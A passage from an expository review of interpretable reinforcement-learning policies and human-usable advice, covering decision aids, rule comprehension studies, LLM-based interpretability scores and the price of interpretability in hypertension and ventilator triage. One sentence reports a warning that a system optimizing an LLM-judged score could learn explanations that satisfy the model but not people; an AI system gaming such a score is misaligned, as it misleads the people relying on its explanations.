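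This training was weak because the feedback was about the monkey's move, while the skill players lacked was choosing what to uncover. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, instead gave people feedback on how they reached their decisions, and the improvement carried over to harder problems. The flowchart group in the fourth experiment also had its aid on screen throughout, while the feedback group had to remember what it had learned.

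### From flowcharts to instructions

These flowcharts are tedious because the player has to think of a node before checking whether to click it. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) compared the most complicated flowchart with step-by-step instructions for the same strategy. They marked the properties of nodes with colours and told 42 people to click as directed. Agreement with the strategy averaged 85% for the instructions and 69% for the flowchart, and rounds took 21 seconds instead of 32.

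The researchers wrote those instructions by hand, then built a program to generate them. The program checks which part of the formula is true at each of the expert's clicks, puts the parts in the order in which they apply, and looks for a condition that marks the end of each step. For the game with the largest values at the top, it produced the instruction to uncover the highest covered nodes *until* all the top ones are uncovered or the last one shows the best possible value. The new stopping condition also removes the six wasteful clicks.

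In a second experiment, 109 people planned a road trip and chose a mortgage. About half of them received generated instructions, which they were free to ignore, and this group did better at both tasks. This is better evidence for practical use than the monkey game, where people were told to follow the advice.

### Planning a route by choosing the destination first

Exact methods can find an expert policy only for small planning problems. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) made larger problems manageable by splitting the plan in two. Their program first learns how to choose a destination by its own value, then how to choose a route to it, and never compares routes to different destinations. With M destinations and N places on the way to each, the number of look-ups to choose from falls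 from about M × N to M + N. For five destinations with 17 places each, that is 22 instead of 85.

Without the split, the method could handle problems with 36 nodes in eight hours of computing. The split and a faster way of calculating the value of a look-up raised that to 540 nodes. The strategies were about as good as before when destinations differed more in value than routes did. When destinations varied only about a third as much as routes, the split lowered the score by 10%.

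Consul and colleagues taught the strategy to people in a flight-planning game with ten destinations. Players watched ten demonstrations and then planned 15 flights without help. They averaged 204 points, compared with 177 for players who had practised alone, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Players trained with feedback on a smaller version of the game averaged 167. The demonstrations contained no if-then rules, so the experiment is better evidence for the strategy than for any wording of it.

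### A loss that occurs one time in ten

The program's habit of settling on a destination can lead to large losses. Consul and colleagues tested this with four destinations worth between 0 and 100 points. Every route to a given destination passes through the same airport, which has a 10% chance of carrying a loss of 1,500 points. Looking up an airport deducts ten points. The best approach is to choose a destination, check its risky airport and switch to another destination if the loss is there.

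| Strategy | Program's average score | Average score of people who watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches destination after finding the loss | 51 | −27 |
| Never switches | −80 | −94 |

The careless strategy looks better most of the time. The risk lowers its score by an average of 150 points per round, so it must earn about 70 points in rounds without the loss, which is more than the careful strategy's overall average. Someone who watched five rounds of it would have a 59% chance of never seeing the loss.

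AI-Interpret could easily leave out the switch. Suppose the expert makes five decisions per round and switches in one round out of ten. Switches are then 2% of the records, and if they form a separate cluster, the program discards them before searching. The result would fail the test in step 6, because a strategy that loses 80 points can't earn 70% of the expert's 51. But the program responds to a failed test by deleting more records, so it can't bring the switches back and would probably end without a solution. Leaving out a less valuable exception could go unnoticed, because the test allows a formula to lose up to 30% of the expert's reward.

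### Paying a price for each intervention

Another approach is to leave out decisions because they matter little, however easy or hard they are to describe. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, start with a default policy and train a program to decide when to override it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task with states, actions and rewards.) They add one "lazy" action, which leaves the decision to the default policy. Every other action costs a penalty η. The program should then intervene only where the *lazy-gap* is larger than the penalty:

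$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]>\eta$$

Here π̄ is the default policy, and the Q-values include any future penalties. The gap is the reward lost by leaving this one decision to the default. Apart from the penalties, it is the same loss ℓ used to measure a copy's mistakes in the row of rooms.

For example, suppose the default is the operator who always sends the robot searching. On a low battery with two periods left, recharging had a Q-value of 3 and searching 1.5, so the gap is 1.5. The program intervenes and recharges if the penalty is 1, but lets the operator search if it is 2. Raising η therefore lowers coverage, removing the decisions with the smallest benefit first.

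Jacq and colleagues tried this in a grid world with three rivers. The default policy was perfect on land but moved at random on the bridges, where a wrong step carried a 100-point penalty. The program took control only on the bridges. In Atari games, the default moved at random everywhere. On *Gravitar*, the program earned almost as much as a standard learning algorithm while choosing fewer than 10% of the moves, and on *Zaxxon* it earned 80% as much with fewer than 30%.

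The lazy-gap also handles rare disasters well. Once a player has found the 1,500-point loss, switching destinations is worth so much that any sensible penalty is small in comparison, however rarely this happens. The program only has to encounter the situation often enough in training to learn its value.

The result is a set of states, which may have no short description. In the Atari games, a neural network decided when to intervene, and Jacq and colleagues interpreted its choices by looking at the screen. In *Breakout*, it took control just before the ball reached the paddle, which would make a good tip. Other sets of states may be impossible to describe in one sentence, and they did not test whether people could use any of these sets.

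The penalty is also wrong for human advice. The penalty of η applies each time a program intervenes, so an exception that hardly ever arises adds almost nothing to the total penalty. But a person has to remember the exception whether it arises or not. For advice, it would make more sense to penalize each condition in the rule and compare that penalty with the total reward the condition saves.

### What people do without advice

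A tip, by definition, leaves people to use their own judgement wherever it doesn't apply, which is the usual defence of low coverage. This helps when people already play those states well, but it also leaves any mistakes they were making there uncorrected.

The flight-planning experiment suggests that people's judgement can't always be relied on to fill the gaps. Players who had watched the strategy that never switches were free to check the risky airports and change destination, but they averaged −94 points, not significantly better than the −103 of players who had seen no demonstration. Their scores also varied much less (a standard deviation of 52 points instead of 174) and were close to the −80 of the strategy they had watched. Many of them seem to have copied it, including the omission. Unlike a tip that doesn't apply, a demonstration that leaves out a danger shows an apparently competent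 player ignoring it.

Flowcharts with complete coverage have a similar problem. The instruction "Click it" looks the same whether it rests on hundreds of the expert's decisions or on none, so a player can't tell when to rely on their own judgement instead. AI-Interpret could mark the difference because it keeps track of the clusters it deletes. A third endpoint, "decide for yourself", could cover states that resemble the deleted records. This would lower the flowchart's coverage, but players would know when to use their own judgement.

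## Measuring whether people understand a set of rules

Researchers who merge rules or leave cases out usually assume that people will understand the shorter advice better. Saulières calls a policy "inherently understandable" if its form makes it interpretable, for example because it is a set of rules or an equation. Nobody has to consult a reader to apply this definition. A stricter one depends on what a person can do with the rules:

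- predict the action in a given state
- carry out the rules while the task is under way
- notice an error
- say what would have to change for the action to change

### Predicting an action without understanding the rules

Suppose an operator has this list for the can-collecting robot:

> 1. If the battery is low, recharge.
> 2. Otherwise, if the office is crowded, wait.
> 3. Otherwise, if it is evening, recharge.
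> 4. Otherwise, search.

When it is evening, the office is empty and the battery is low, the operator needs only the first line to predict that the robot will recharge. It is harder to say what would change the action, because the operator has to read the whole list to find that no single change would. For example, if the battery were full, the third line would apply and the robot would still recharge.

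If somebody swaps the first two lines by mistake, the operator can still predict every action, including that a robot with a low battery will wait in a crowd. But to recognize the mistake, the operator has to know something about batteries that the list doesn't contain. Carrying out the list is a different task, because an operator at work has to remember the order of the lines and look to see whether the office is crowded, which is given in a written question.

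When rules use learned features, people can predict a policy's actions without understanding them at all. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, turned a program that plays *Ms. Pac-Man* into a decision tree. A neural network first compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, which the tree compares with thresholds. In one worked example, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and arrives at action 7. Anyone can make these comparisons without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Qian and Zhao tested comprehension by asking people to work out the action from the policy, which a person could do without knowing what the game is.

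*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) leaves this test to a later version of the method. One of its three *Ms. Pac-Man* networks took the same action throughout the recorded games. A decision tree that copies that network needs no questions, so every reader would get a perfect score.

A reader can also understand the rules and still mispredict the policy they imitate. The decision trees in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) matched their agents' actions 78% of the time in one environment and 75% in another, so someone who applied a tree perfectly would still mispredict about one action in four.

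### Counting rules instead of asking readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually measure the complexity of the rules instead. Common measures are the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule, the depth of a tree and the number of distinct features. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's endpoints, though they say controlled user studies are still necessary. Terra and colleagues count the alternative conditions in an explanation. They also count conditions listed under more than one action, because these leave the reader unsure which action the program will take.

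A decision tree's depth and total size can differ greatly. A complete tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but a reader answers only ten of them to find an action. Depth therefore matters most to someone who needs one decision, while total size matters most to someone checking the whole policy for errors.

Two rule sets can also agree on every count and differ in difficulty. Compare these:

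> **A.** If the battery is low, recharge. Otherwise, if the office is crowded, wait. Otherwise, search.

> **B.** If the robot has searched three times since it last recharged, recharge. Otherwise, if more people have arrived than left since noon, wait. Otherwise, search.

Rule sets A and B each have three rules, two conditions, two distinct features and a depth of two. The operator can apply A after a glance at the robot and the room, but has to keep three running counts to apply B. A written test would probably not show this difference, because the questions would supply the counts.

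### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed test of such counts in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They invented rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each line of a rule set gave some conditions and the kinds of food or medicine that suited an alien who met them.

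For each rule set, participants answered three kinds of question. They chose a suitable recommendation (prediction), judged whether a given recommendation was suitable (verification), or said whether that judgement would change if one fact about the alien changed (a *counterfactual* question). The researchers varied three things in separate experiments:

- **Length:** two, five or ten lines, with two or five items in each line's output.
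- **New concepts:** one, three or five combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. Some rule sets gave each combination a name and defined it on a separate line, while others spelled it out wherever it occurred.
- **Repetition:** each condition appeared two, three, four or five times.

The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The last row comes from the experiments on length.

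| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual question instead of prediction | 21.0 | 13.7 |

One new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of concepts was clear for both meals and medicines, but the effect of repetition could be due to chance. For length, the article reports a significant effect only for meals, though its table shows stronger evidence for medicines. Counting lines or conditions would therefore miss the kind of complexity that added the most time in these experiments.

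People were also faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they gave it a name. Every question was about a new alien with new rules, so participants had to learn a name and then hardly used it. The result seems to count against defining terms in advice that people use only briefly. Someone who follows the same advice for months might well benefit from the name, but the experiment didn't test this.

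None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the difficulty showed up as slower answers. Someone who has to act within seconds can't take that extra time. The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the length experiment that used medicines, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for predictions, even though a counterfactual question had only two possible answers.

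The results describe people who were already fairly good at the task. The analysis includes 367 of the 900 people recruited, because the researchers excluded the rest, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The ranking of the effects may also be unstable. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported that extra lines slowed people down the most and found a clearer effect of repetition.

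### Tables, trees and lists

A rule set's format matters as well as its size. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and rules in a credit-scoring experiment, reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Lage and colleagues, participants were more accurate with tables and preferred them. A table can be longer than an equivalent tree because it repeats conditions in every row, but a reader only has to find the right row. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from separate rules than from an ordered list, where a reader has to rule out every earlier line before using a later one.

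Few such experiments use policies from reinforcement learning. Silva and colleagues ran one with 15 participants for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Each participant received a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network that had been simplified to keep the arithmetic manageable. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

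Participants rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with both. When they were later shown the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The researchers reported ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, so a policy that people read quickly but misunderstood could still have scored well. The experiment also compared formats but not sizes, so it supports choosing a small tree over a network but gives no reason to prefer four rules to eight.

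No one had to balance a pole, either. A controller for this task makes many decisions per second, too many for a person to work through a tree each time. The monkey game is better evidence of how well people carry out a policy, because Becker and colleagues compared the flowchart with step-by-step instructions by measuring what people clicked.

### Timing a computer instead of a person

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure readability without human participants. They trained roughly 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks. They used the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for a reader's effort in working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

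To compare the policies fairly, the researchers first "unfolded" each one into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. This was necessary because optimized software hides complexity. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

Which type of policy was easiest depended on the measure. Trees were easier than neural networks when judged by time, but a small network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size, because the program for a tree includes branches that a single decision never uses. Kohler and colleagues regard this as support for their method, because earlier user studies had favoured trees over formulas, while the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had argued that a compact network could be easier to read than a very deep tree. But Kohler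 and colleagues recruited no participants, so they can't show how well either measure predicts the effort of a person reading these policies.

Processing time and program size are probably poor measures of how easily people can understand a program. One example program drives a weak car out of a valley, and each decision requires six multiplications with numbers such as 30.830. A processor does these almost instantly, but a person would have to work them out on paper. Renaming the variable "s[0]" to "battery_level" makes a program longer and so worsens its size score, although most people would find it easier to read.

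### Asking one language model to rebuild the policy

A language model can at least react to the meaning of a program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had one model explain a policy in everyday language and another reconstruct the policy from the explanation. A third rejected explanations that used programming jargon, since line-by-line instructions would let the second model copy even an unreadable program. The score for a set of n policies is

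$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi}B\big(\pi,\;R(E(\pi))\big)$$

where E(π) is the explanation of policy π, R is the reconstruction, and B measures how similarly the original and the reconstruction behave. The researchers made five reconstructions from each explanation and kept the best.

They had no human ratings to compare with, so they made programs harder to read on purpose, by adding lines that changed nothing. The policies play *MicroRTS*, a simple strategy game. The table shows how often the reconstruction chose the same action as the original:

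| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a program | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fall as expected. As a baseline, the researchers compared each of the 20 policies with another picked at random from the same set, and the actions matched 73.3% of the time. With the most useless lines, the explanation scored 73.2%, no better than a random pick.

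The experiment shows that useless code confuses a language model, but not that the score would rank two clean policies as people would. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard and that a model may know far more about strategy games than a beginner does. They also warn against training a system to maximize the score, because the system could learn to produce explanations that help the second model but not a person.

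### Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does include a language model's score in the training objective, but a different one. The system decides when to issue heat warnings, or which patients should wear one of a few monitoring devices. At each step, a language model proposes five rules, such as issuing a warning above 105 °F if at least three warnings remain. A small trained network selects one, and the language model chooses an action based on it.

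The language model then answers three yes-or-no questions about the selected rule. Is the rule enough on its own to infer the best action? Does it contain enough detail about when it applies to the current state? Is it compatible with the action taken? The score is the share of "yes" answers, and the system adds it to the task reward.

The answer to the third question was "yes" at every step, so that question didn't distinguish between rules, and the score could never fall below one third. The other two questions reward a rule for fitting the current state. A rule such as "the heat index is 107 °F today, so issue a warning" could get full marks but be useless the next day. When Tec and colleagues removed the score from training, the answers to the second question got worse, which they interpret as a shift towards more generic rules. A generic rule might be better for someone who has to remember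 one piece of advice.

Tec and colleagues showed 40 survey participants pairs of explanations, one from their system and one from a language model that reasoned without selected rules. Most participants preferred the new system's explanations. GPT-4o, a larger model than the one that scored the rules, chose them in all but one case. The researchers cite this agreement as a reason to trust the rule scores.

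The survey doesn't validate the rule scores, because participants compared explanations written after the decision, not the rules. They said which explanations they preferred but didn't try to infer an action from a rule, which is what the first question is about. A person can prefer a fluent explanation and still be unable to predict what the system will do next.

Another result from the same survey suggests caution even about explanations. Participants and the language model agreed on which system was better, but they disagreed on how often the comparison system invented information. In one of the patient-monitoring tasks, 42% of people's responses reported invented information in that system's explanations, compared with 82% of the model's.

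*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, though it studies written objectives for chatbots rather than policies. Fifteen people and a language model scored responses against the same descriptions. Over 400 judgements, the correlation was 0.497, so the model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's scores. The model's scores may be good enough to compare averages over many rules, but they are weak evidence about any one rule.

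### From shorter to easier to better used

The case for short advice combines several claims:

1. People can apply shorter advice more quickly on paper.
2. They also make fewer mistakes with it.
3. What they can do on paper, they can do during the task.
4. They are more likely to use advice that they find easy, and to use it well.

Experiments support the first claim, except that a short rule containing a new concept can take longer than several plain ones. In the experiments with aliens, cutting ten lines to two saved only eight or nine seconds.

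The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Lage and colleagues review an experiment on housing prices in which people predicted a model's output less accurately from longer explanations. They also mention studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. In another study, people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. A single rule that covers 10% of states is easy to learn, but it can leave a person with a poor idea of the whole policy.

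The third claim is largely untested, since experiments usually supply the facts that a person at work would have to notice or remember. Players in the kitchen pilots couldn't use several tips together, which suggests that length is a problem during a task. But the pilots don't show whether the players misunderstood the tips, forgot them or had trouble combining them.

On the fourth claim, participants in the experiments with aliens did rate the quicker rule sets as easier. Lage and colleagues note that online workers may like quick questions because these let them earn more per hour. They also cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or missing explanations prevented this but lowered trust. If that holds for if-then advice, shortening it could make people less willing to follow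 it, even when they understand it.

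## How much performance a simple policy gives up

Even people who understand short advice and follow it perfectly can lose something by it, because the best policy may not fit into a few rules. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, define the *price of interpretability* as the gap in return between the best policy of all and the best policy in a restricted class:

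$$\text{price}(\Pi_I)=J(\pi^*)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J(\pi)$$

Here Π_I is the set of interpretable policies, such as all decision trees with at most seven questions. The performance loss is never negative. It can't rise when the set grows, because the larger set still contains every policy in the smaller one. For a tip, the set consists of a person's own policy combined with each possible tip, so the loss includes the effect of every mistake that the best tip leaves uncorrected.

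### The price and the search loss

A program that looks for a simple policy may not find the best one in the class. If it finds π̂ instead, the total loss is the price plus a *search loss*:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\text{price}(\Pi_I)+\Big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\Big)$$

In this invented task, the best policy of any size earns 100 points. B marks the best policy with a given number of rules, and F marks the one that a program found.

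```
Return
 100 |                 B    B
  90 |            B         F
  80 |       B
  70 |            F    F
  60 |
  50 |  B
  40 |       F
  30 |  F
     +-------------------------
        1    2    3    4    5   rules
```

Limiting the policy to three rules loses 10 points, and the search loses 20. Limiting it to four rules loses nothing, but the program still loses 30 points because it searches badly. Someone who saw only the F's would wrongly attribute that 30-point loss to using four readable rules.

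Researchers often don't know the best policy's return, so they measure the gap from a neural network's return instead. The gap can then be negative, as it was for ProRL's short scheduling programs. A negative gap means the network was not optimal.

### A treatment plan that never steps down

Garcia and colleagues calculated how much performance a simple policy gives up when it is used to choose drugs for high blood pressure, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In their model, a doctor chooses a treatment once a year for ten years. The state includes the patient's age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, as well as a health condition such as "healthy", "survived a stroke this year" or "has a history of heart attack".

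An action is a combination of up to five standard doses from five types of drug. Two of the types may be harmful together, so combinations containing both are excluded, which leaves 196 possible treatments. A standard risk calculator gives the yearly chance of a heart attack or stroke, and treatment lowers it. The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health counts as less. Each drug reduces the reward slightly because of its side effects, and the final reward is the QALYs that the patient can still expect after the ten years.

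The best policy in this model can look strange. For a 45-year-old with mildly high blood pressure (stage 1 hypertension), it prescribes one drug while the patient is healthy and none after a heart attack or stroke. Garcia and colleagues say this is probably because preventing a first event is worth the drug's side effects, but after an event the side effects outweigh the benefit.

Doctors expect sicker patients to receive at least as much treatment as healthier ones. The researchers therefore call a plan interpretable if it is *monotone*, meaning that treatment never gets weaker as health gets worse. They ranked the six conditions of living patients by severity and the treatments by how much they should reduce risk. They also tried a looser version, the *class-ordered monotone* plan, which requires only that the number of drugs never falls as health gets worse.

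Ordinary dynamic programming, which picks the best action for each state separately, doesn't work here because giving healthy patients a strong treatment forces the plan to give all sicker patients one at least as strong. The best compromise depends on how many patients start in each condition. It may be best to prescribe the drug in every condition if nearly all patients start out healthy, and in none if most have already had a stroke.

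The researchers solved the problem with mixed-integer programming, a method that searches over yes-or-no choices and can prove that no better solution exists. Let x(s, a) be 1 if the plan prescribes treatment a in condition s, and 0 otherwise. The monotone restriction is then

$$x(s,a)\le\sum_{a'\ge a}x(s+1,a')$$

If the plan prescribes a in one condition, it must prescribe a or something stronger in the next worse one.

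The data came from 4,590 participants in a national health survey. They represent 66.5 million Americans aged 40 to 60 who have never had a heart attack or stroke. The table compares each plan with the 2017 clinical guidelines, per 100,000 patients:

| Plan | QALYs gained | Heart attacks and strokes prevented | Price in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 3,262.01 | 305.98 | 0 |
| Best class-ordered monotone plan | 3,246.62 | 305.10 | 15.38 |
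| Best monotone plan | 3,246.46 | 305.09 | 15.55 |

A monotone plan gains about 12 days of healthy life per person over the guidelines, about 80 minutes less than the best policy. Essentially none of this gap comes from the solver failing to find the best monotone plan, because the researchers included only patients for whom it finished within an hour. In the main analysis, this left out 16,220 of the 66.5 million people.

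The gain over the guidelines is less certain than the loss from simplifying the policy. Garcia and colleagues optimized their plans in the same model that they used for the comparison, while the experts who wrote the guidelines had other evidence and aims. Any error in the model therefore favours the new plans over the guidelines. In the paper's table, the monotone plan loses 34 QALYs for people with elevated blood pressure below the threshold for hypertension, 19 for stage 1 and 30 for stage 2. These figures don't support the paper's statement that the loss generally rises with blood pressure.

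### What makes the price so low?

The researchers also tested the opposite restriction, under which treatment may never get *stronger* as health gets worse. In this analysis, which covered fewer patients, the opposite restriction lost 18.2 QALYs and the original lost 18.3. These similar losses suggest that the order of the health conditions was not the main source of loss.

A better explanation is that all the patients start out healthy and most stay healthy, and neither rule does much to restrict their treatment. The remaining loss may come from requiring that treatment never decrease from year to year, which both versions seem to do. Giving every starting state equal weight, so that sicker patients counted for much more, raised the loss from the monotone plan to 129 QALYs.

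The loss also depends on how the drugs are ranked. When the researchers ranked them by their effect on diastolic pressure, which the risk calculator doesn't use, the monotone plan's loss rose to 71 QALYs. The class-ordered plan lost only 20, because it can choose freely among treatments in the same class.

### Is a monotone plan easy to understand?

Garcia and colleagues say they don't use "interpretable" to mean explainable or transparent. A doctor who knows that a plan is monotone still can't predict which drug the next patient will get. With six conditions and 196 treatments, there are about 85 billion monotone plans for one year, and the program calculates a separate plan for every patient.

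The strange policy for the 45-year-old, on the other hand, is easy to understand. It prescribes one drug while the patient is healthy and none afterwards, and doctors would object to it because they understand it. Monotone plans may be more acceptable to doctors because they match what doctors expect, but they aren't necessarily short.

The best monotone plan usually prescribed the same treatment in every condition within a given year. A doctor could easily remember such a plan for one patient, but requiring a plan to be monotone does not guarantee that it will be this simple.

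The exact method also needs a complete model of how patients' health changes. In *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension*, Marrero and Yi instead learned monotone plans from 100,000 simulated health histories for each of a few typical patients. For a patient with stage 2 hypertension, the best monotone plan prescribed three drugs at half dose. The learned plan started with two at half dose and moved up to two at full dose if the patient's health got worse. The learned plans fell short of the best policy, monotone or not, by at most 0.007 QALYs, or about two and a half days of healthy life. This shortfall includes both the loss from requiring a monotone plan and the loss from not finding the best one.

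### The best tree with seven questions

A limit on size is closer to what readers of a policy need. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer looked for the best tree at most three questions deep, which has no more than seven questions and eight endpoints. They also used mixed-integer programming. Their program works with f(s, a), the number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. It maximizes the total reward, Σ f(s, a) r(s, a), while keeping the visits consistent:

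$$\sum_a f(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,f(s',a)$$

The left side counts visits to state s. The right side adds the chance of starting there, p₀(s), to the arrivals from other states. Further constraints force all the actions to come from a single small tree. The solver keeps improving its tree while lowering an upper limit on the reward any such tree could get. When the tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is the best of its size.

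The researchers compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 tasks. Returns are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The solver finished within two hours on seven tasks, including these four:

| Task | Best tree | VIPER's tree | Price | VIPER's search loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
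| Traffic lights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |

On the other three tasks, both methods scored 1.00. Seven questions were therefore nearly enough on every task where the solver finished, and most of VIPER's loss was search loss.

In the frozen lake tasks, the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and each move may slip to either side. On a 12 × 12 lake, VIPER's teacher often walks through the right side of the grid. VIPER used some of its few endpoints to copy the teacher's moves there, although a player following its small tree rarely got that far. That left too few endpoints to avoid the holes on the other side. VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while the best tree the solver had found after two hours scored 0.68.

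On the six unfinished tasks, the results give only an upper limit on how much performance the best small tree gives up. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the solver's tree scored 0.43 and VIPER's scored 0.80, so the best small tree gives up at most 0.20. On five of the 13 tasks, the best tree that either method found was still 0.20 to 0.48 short of the best policy, so Vos and Verwer go too far when they conclude that small tasks involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. Better small trees may exist for those five tasks, or small trees may really give up that much.

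The solver also needs every state and transition specified in advance. The largest of the 13 tasks had 2,424 states, far fewer than the kitchen game has.

### Trees for rationing ventilators

In a pandemic, a hospital may have to decide who gets a ventilator and, later, who keeps it. New York State's guidelines set three decision points: when a patient first needs a ventilator, after 48 hours and after 120 hours. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) looks for a policy with a small decision tree for each point.

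Fitting a tree to each decision of the best unrestricted policy can give poor advice, because each of those decisions is best only if the best decisions follow, and a simplified policy may not make them. For example, when the can-collecting robot had a low battery and two periods left, recharging was best because the robot would search next. If the simplified policy always waits in the last period, recharging now earns 0 + 1 = 1 point in total and waiting earns 1 + 1 = 2, so the robot should wait, even though the unrestricted policy recharges.

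Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore work backwards. They choose the last tree first, calculate the values that result from following it, and use those values to choose the tree before it. This still doesn't guarantee the best trees, because the best tree at each point depends on which patients reach it, and that depends on earlier trees they haven't chosen yet. They give every state equal weight instead. The best policy of this kind may even need to use a patient's history, but they left such policies out as impractical.

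The simulation used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in New York. In it, the decision trees led to up to 25% fewer excess deaths from ventilator shortages than the state's guidelines or a first-come, first-served rule. This is good evidence that readable rules can improve on existing ones, but measuring how much performance they give up would require a comparison with the best unrestricted policy.

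### When records can't reveal the best return

Researchers who have only patient records may not be able to measure how much performance a simple policy gives up. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fitted decision trees to doctors' past decisions in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Their simplest policy recommends the treatment doctors most often chose for similar patients.

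To estimate how a policy would perform, they reweighted the records, giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched what the policy would have chosen. If few patients match, the estimate rests on very little data. The *effective sample size* expresses this as an equivalent number of patients. For sepsis, on a scale from −100 (nobody survives) to 100 (everybody survives), the average estimates included these:

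| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment, from the trees | 74.1 | 64 |
| Neural network trained by deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Taken at face value, the trees give up 15 points compared with the network, and choosing treatments at random is better than both. But the estimates for the network and for random choice each rest on an effective sample size of fewer than two patients, so neither can be used as the best return when calculating how much performance the trees give up.

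The comparison with doctors is more reliable, especially for arthritis. There, the tree-based policy outperformed actual treatment by 1.8 points on an index of disease activity, with an effective sample size of 406. Matsson and colleagues caution that the records may omit something that influenced both the doctors' choices and how patients fared.

### A linear formula for each region

Some policies don't fit into one simple form but can be divided into simple parts. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and copies the network's actions in each region with a linear formula. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. The method adds a region where the formulas copy the network badly and merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas.

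| Task | Regions in the published policy | Network's mean return | Mean return of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal without falling into a pit | 13 | 16.60 | 12.66 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | 32 | 93.48 | 93.53 |

These results give one point on each of two curves, so they don't show how return grows with the number of regions. The number of regions needed also depends on the method. For the same kind of car, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' merged rules matched their network with two formulas.

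In the task with the pit, the loss was uneven across runs, which the average alone does not show. The median return fell by only 1.6 points, but the mean fell by 3.9 because some runs ended in the pit and lost 10 points. Deproost and colleagues suggest using more regions or more complex formulas around the pit, which would make the policy longer in the one place where mistakes lose many points.

They also admit that the borders between regions are hard to interpret. To follow the 13-region policy by hand, a person would have to find the nearest of 13 points and then calculate two formulas, one for each direction of movement.

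### Does a good simple policy usually exist?

Vos and Verwer cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes the common assumption that readable models must perform worse. Rudin's argument is about models that make predictions. Applied to policies, it runs roughly like this:

1. Many different policies earn almost as much as the best one.
2. Among so many good policies, at least one is likely to be simple.
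3. A good search can find it.

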